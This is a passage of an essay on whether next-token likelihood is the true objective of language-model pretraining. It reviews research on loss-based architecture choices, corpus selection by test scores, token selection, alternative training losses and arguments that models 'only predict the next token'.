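One way to settle the dispute is to distinguish the objective of the weight updates from that of the developers. The updates reduce next-token loss, while the developers search for capable models. An outsider could check the first claim by reading the training code and the second by seeing which models a developer keeps. The same result can therefore meet one objective and fail the other. For example, an update can reduce loss by moving a model towards a common misconception, and the developers may then use post-training to reverse the effect.

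But developers can stop a run, change its data midway or throw away its result, whereas no weight update changes what they want. Saying that each process has its own objective doesn't tell developers what to do when the objectives conflict, unless one adds that developers reduce the loss to get the abilities they hope for. With that addition, the view comes close to saying that capability is the objective and likelihood the means.

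### A loss as a rule for changing weights

The views so far all treat the loss as a target, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. The alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) suggests an alternative in *Reward is not the optimization target*. In reinforcement learning, people often read a reward as a measure of how good an outcome is. Turner argues that a reward instead reinforces the computations that led to it, so designers should ask what kind of thinking a schedule of rewards will build. He adds briefly that a similar lesson applies to loss signals, which also work by reshaping the network.

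Turner later criticized a popular plan to make AI systems safe by writing "what we want" into a loss function and then getting the system to care only about that function. According to the summary in *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), from the AI safety research centre CHAI, he argues that each step contains an unnecessary difficulty or assumption.

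On this view, next-token loss need not be anyone's goal in pretraining. It is a rule for changing weights, and developers use it because of the networks it tends to produce. This view is useful because it draws attention to how training proceeds. Two rules can favour exactly the same predictions and still produce different networks, so we can't tell what training will produce just from knowing which predictor would have the lowest loss.

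Some readers of *Reward is not the optimization target* thought the disagreement was mainly about words. A co-author of an earlier paper on the subject commented that one can call reward an objective and still hold that it affects behaviour only by reinforcing computations in the model. He argued that refusing to call it an objective implies nothing further about how training works.

That objection is stronger for pretraining than for reinforcement learning. Pretraining computes next-token loss on every batch and updates the weights to lower it, and the loss falls so regularly that researchers can often forecast it. It is reasonable to call this loss an "objective", as long as the word isn't taken to mean that developers value low loss for its own sake.

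### Choosing settings and architectures by loss

Developers make some decisions by comparing losses, which seems to favour the view that likelihood is the objective. Lourie and colleagues used this method to study whether a Transformer should normalize the input to each layer, as most current models do, or keep the older order that KEEL uses. The field once took years to answer this question.

The researchers trained models with 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, trying between 128 and 512 combinations of settings for each design and size. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them against the largest. They needed this many runs because small models are very sensitive to their settings. In a related experiment, a search over four combinations per size showed no scaling law, while a search over 256 gave an accurate one.

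The newer design normalizes the input and gave better results than the older one at the sizes the researchers tested, which agrees with current practice. When they extrapolated with a separately estimated floor for each design, the older one overtook the newer one at sizes far beyond the data, but it stayed behind when they assumed a shared floor. They preferred the newer design partly because the older one was harder to tune throughout.

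Before relying on the loss, they plotted accuracy on several tests, including ARC-Easy, and found that models of both designs followed the same trend. If the trends had differed, a lower loss would not have been a reason to prefer one design. This check makes sense only if loss is a proxy for capability. So even a decision based on loss can fit the view that capability is the objective, although a researcher who cared only about likelihood would have chosen the same design.

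### Choosing a corpus by test scores

Loss is a poor guide to the choice of corpus, because changing the validation text can change which corpus looks better. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) therefore judged corpora by test scores. In their public contest, entrants change only the training text. They can filter a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages, and in one track they can also add text from elsewhere. They then train a model with a fixed recipe, at one of five scales from 412 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and test it on 53 downstream tasks.

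The recipe uses an ordinary next-token Transformer, but the contest ranks entries by task accuracy rather than loss. The main scores are accuracy on MMLU, average accuracy on 22 tasks that give a clear signal even for small models, and average accuracy on all 53 tasks.

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments and found that filtering documents with a trained model was the key step. Depending on the filter, 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on about 280 billion tokens scored from 35 to 44 percent on MMLU. Of the classifiers they tried, a simple one based on pairs of adjacent words did best. People's judgements of quality were of limited use in finding good training data. The choice of program for extracting text from web pages changed scores on the 22 core tasks by at least 2.5 points.

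The team used its best corpus to train a model with about 7 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64 percent on MMLU, close to the 66 percent of Llama 3 8B, which took 6.6 times as much compute to train.

Small models' scores were a good guide to which corpora would work for large models. Li and colleagues compared ten ways of preparing the data and found that scores at 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 412 million and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion. A developer can therefore choose a corpus by testing the capabilities of smaller models, using moderate compute, without relying on loss as a proxy.

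In this case each run optimizes likelihood, but capability, measured by test scores, determines the choice. It is the clearest example of one process inside another. It also shows the weakness of test scores as an objective, because an entrant could score higher if the corpus contained test questions. Li and colleagues therefore released tools for finding such questions, asked entrants to report any overlap, and planned further checks on the highest scorers.

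### Training on selected tokens

Filtering changes which documents count towards the loss. Lin and colleagues went further and selected individual tokens. They had found that average loss falls smoothly even though the loss on individual tokens changes in very different ways. When they continued training TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web pages, the loss fell noticeably on only 26 percent of validation tokens. It stayed low on 51 percent, stayed high on 11 percent and rose on 12 percent.

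They first train a reference model on a small collection of high-quality text, using ordinary next-token loss. For each token in the larger corpus, they subtract the reference model's loss from that of the model in training. A large difference suggests that the token is predictable but that the model in training has not yet learned to predict it. The difference is small for tokens that both models predict well and for tokens that neither can predict. In each batch, only the tokens with the largest differences count towards the loss.

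The following losses are made up to show how the selection works when 60 percent of tokens count:

| Token | Loss of the model in training | Loss of the reference model | Difference | Counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result of a sum | 2.5 | 0.4 | 2.1 | Yes |
| Name of a theorem | 3.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Yes |
| "Therefore" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Yes |
| Digit of a phone number | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.0 | No |
| Closing bracket | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | No |

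The ordinary loss on these tokens would be 1.82 nats, the mean of all five. The selective loss is 2.23 nats, the mean of the first three. The model still uses the other two as context but is not trained to predict them.

Lin and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the same mathematical web pages, using TinyLlama and Mistral-7B, a larger open model. They tested the results by showing each model a few solved examples before every question. The table gives accuracy in percent:

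| Starting model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | None | 2.9 | 3.2 | 13.4 |
| TinyLlama | All tokens | 6.4 | 2.4 | 21.6 |
| TinyLlama | Selected tokens | 29.8 | 14.0 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 41.2 | 11.6 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | All tokens | 42.9 | 22.2 | 55.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Selected tokens | 66.9 | 31.0 | 66.2 |

The gains are large, but part of them may come from familiarity with the tests. The reference model was trained on half a billion tokens of mathematical text, some of it written by GPT models, and its scores determined which tokens the new model was trained on. The models trained on all tokens did not use a reference model. When Lin and colleagues later fine-tuned all the models on the same 69,000 worked solutions and let them use tools, selecting tokens still helped, but less. For Mistral-7B, the lead on GSM8K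 shrank from 24.0 to 3.8 points.

This is good evidence that developers will give up likelihood on the whole corpus to gain ability. Lin and colleagues chose which text the model should predict well because they wanted a model that was better at mathematics. Someone who thinks likelihood is the objective can still argue that they changed the text and kept likelihood as the measure, since the selective loss is made of log probabilities and they report better perplexity on benchmark text.

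### Changing the formula

Other methods change what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, the model predicts several tokens ahead from the same position. With two tokens, the loss at a position is

−log p(next token | text so far) − log p(token after that | text so far)

In ordinary training, the model sees the next token before it predicts the one after it, but here it has to predict both from the same text. Bachmann and Nagarajan used a version of this idea to overcome ordinary training's failure on their path-finding puzzles.

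The new loss changed which weights training was likely to reach, but not which next-token predictions were best, since a perfect next-token predictor would already solve those puzzles. The result therefore supports the view that a loss is a rule for changing weights. It also fits the view that capability is the objective, since the reason for using the new loss was that models trained with the old one could not find the path.

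Reinforcement pretraining departs further from ordinary training. In one form, introduced in 2025, the model writes out reasoning before it predicts the next token of ordinary text, and earns a reward if the prediction is right. The corpus supplies the answers, so nobody has to write practice problems.

Rewarding correct guesses and maximising likelihood can favour different models. If half of all writers follow "the cat sat" with "down", a quarter with "on" and a quarter with "still", a model that guesses in these proportions is right 37.5 percent of the time, while one that always guesses "down" is right 50 percent of the time. The reward therefore favours the second model, but next-token loss favours the first, because the loss is infinite for a model that gives "on" and "still" no probability.

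Other versions reward the model for how much its reasoning raises the log probability of the actual next token. Likelihood is still the measure, but the model has to learn to reason before it predicts. Neither kind is a compute-efficient way to lower the loss, because writing out the reasoning takes extra computation. Developers have a reason to use that computation if they want models that reason well.

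### "It only predicts the next token"

People also argue from the training objective that a language model cannot really answer questions, reason or understand, because it only predicts the next token. The premise is common in neutral descriptions too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a large language model as a machine that predicts the next token.

*Taming AI Bots* (2023) gives a technical version of the argument. It states that if pretraining succeeds, the model's representation of a text contains as much information as possible about the next token and as little as possible about every other task, including attributing meaning to sentences. It concludes that a pretrained model contains no meaning.

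Predicting the next token often requires information that other tasks also need. The word after "This movie is" depends on whether the review is favourable, so the best representation for prediction keeps that information. Saunshi and colleagues' classifier could sort film reviews using GPT-2's internal features, although GPT-2 had not been pretrained specifically for that task. Whether such information amounts to meaning is a philosophical question, but the training objective does not exclude the ability to classify reviews.

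Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask where this kind of reduction should stop. Prediction consists of linear algebra, so one could equally say that a language model only crunches numbers. They think this goes too far, because designers shaped the arithmetic to predict tokens. In their view, a thing's function depends on what people have optimized it for, and that function can change.

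They give the example of Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner. It became a toy when the manufacturer both sold it as one and altered it for play, for instance by adding colours. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water. The philosophers conclude that it is still a water displacer because, as far as they can tell, its makers never reformulated it for lubrication. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because developers use post-training to make them better at answering questions and giving advice.

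The contest in *DataComp-LM* suggests that, by this test, a base model does not resemble WD-40, even though it has had no post-training. When developers choose a corpus by how well the resulting models answer questions, they are already altering the product for its new use without changing the loss formula.

Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that next-token prediction explains too little. Suppose that one model can answer questions about baseball and another can give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction alone cannot explain why their abilities differ. A defender of the claim that models only predict tokens can correctly reply that the two models learned to predict different texts. But this reply no longer explains the difference by token prediction alone, because it also depends on the text and on what each model learned from it.

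They compare the reduction to the view in biology that natural selection acts only on genes, which they think overlooks the organization of whole organisms. The comparison relies partly on a formal similarity between evolution and reinforcement learning. It fits pretraining less well, because pretraining raises the probability of a token taken from the text and does not reward the model for its own choices.

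### From one token to a whole text

A narrower form of the argument is that training on single tokens cannot produce good long texts. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) addresses this by proving that if some program can tell a model's continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss can be reduced further. The theorem is in the tradition of a 1982 result by Yao.

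A simple example shows why. Suppose that a program flags 30 percent of a model's 20-token continuations as suspicious, but only 10 percent of real ones. One can improve the model by dividing the probability of every flagged continuation by 3 and multiplying the probability of every other one by 9/7. The program now flags the model's text exactly as often as real text. On real text, the average loss falls by

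0.1 × log(1/3) + 0.9 × log(9/7) = 0.12 nats

per continuation. A model whose long texts have a detectable flaw has therefore not reached the lowest possible next-token loss. But the gain is only about 0.006 nats per token, so a flaw that is easy to notice in a whole text can have almost no effect on the average. The existence of a better predictor also doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

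One commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, raises a different problem with long texts, crediting the point to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. A model learns to predict text that people wrote, but when it writes, it has to continue its own text. In an account of a chess game, it might wrongly state that a queen has been captured. Chess books rarely contain such mistakes, so the model has seen little text that follows one. If it continues as though the statement were true, the next moves it gives may make no sense.

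Other commenters replied that people also make mistakes and then correct them, and that a model could do the same if it could check its work. The first commenter had informally tested this on a 2023 version of ChatGPT and found that it almost never changed an illegal move when he asked whether the move was legal. Reinforcement learning has since become common in post-training, and it addresses the problem more directly because the model trains on its own answers. LeCun's objection is therefore a better argument against relying on pretraining alone than against the finished systems.

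### Whether human text sets a ceiling

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the claim that a model trained to predict human writing cannot become more capable than the people who wrote it. He argues that predicting a text can be harder than producing it. Someone can multiply the primes 89 and 97 and write down "8633, 89, 97". To predict the 89, a reader has to factor 8633. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 25 primes below 100 would have a loss of 3.22 nats on the 89, while one that could factor would have a loss near zero. With very large primes, the multiplication remains easy, but nobody knows a practical way to find the factors.

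Yudkowsky gives other examples, such as the results section of a scientific paper. The researchers only had to report what they saw, but a model has to predict it from the preceding text. Next-token loss therefore keeps rewarding abilities beyond the writers' own.

Critics accept this conclusion but not all of Yudkowsky's reasoning. He also wrote that the task of predicting text is harder than "being an actual human". One commenter objected that the two tasks do not differ in difficulty in the way he suggests, because brains also predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only that human-level ability is not enough to predict text perfectly.

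A later reviewer accused him of defending the modest claim that GPT models train on a prediction task while also asserting the bolder claim that they are predictors, not imitators. The bolder claim is about what training produces, and it does not follow from the training task. The reviewer added that the question was losing practical relevance by 2024 because developers were also using synthetic data and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

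Yudkowsky's examples refute the claim that human text imposes a ceiling, but they do not show that next-token training will take a model above human level. The commenter who compared the task with human perception also pointed out that some people try to predict winning lottery numbers, and that the difficulty of doing so reveals little about their abilities. Similarly, a model may never learn to factor products of large primes, however much its loss would fall if it did.

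### Looking inside the model and around it

The objective used to build a system need not describe how the system works. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares pretraining to evolution, which selected human brains for survival and reproduction. A person doing a mathematics problem uses a brain that evolution built, but is not thinking about reproduction. The essay argues that training for next-token prediction can likewise produce a model that uses arithmetic to work out a sum.

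As evidence, the essay describes Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks. The model must track its position in the line and compare it with the usual line length. The researchers found that it represents these quantities as positions on curves in a six-dimensional space and compares them by rotating the curves. Predicting a line break is a next-token task, but the model does much more than look up how often a line break follows a particular word.

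Astral Codex Ten also argues that human brains learn largely by predicting what they will sense next, so people are predictors in the same sense as language models. This argument relies on a theory of the brain, and the essay calls the analogy close but not exact. The line-break finding does not depend on that theory, but one such mechanism does not show that the model uses equally good methods for arithmetic or reasoning.

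A system's capabilities also depend on the software around the model. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) accepts that current models work by predicting the next token, but points out that some tokens can be instructions to other programs. For example, GeneGPT lets OpenAI's Codex query public genetics databases over the web. It scored 0.83 on a set of genomics questions, compared with 0.00 to 0.44 for language models without such tools. The paper therefore recommends specifying the tools, the surrounding software and the way the system chooses its tokens, as well as the pretraining objective.

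An argument that next-token prediction leaves a model unable to do something can still succeed if it is about a particular task. The wrong answer may be common in the training text, as with popular misconceptions, or training may let the model avoid learning the skill, as with the path-finding puzzles. In both cases the evidence comes from the text and the training process, and it can change when developers alter either.
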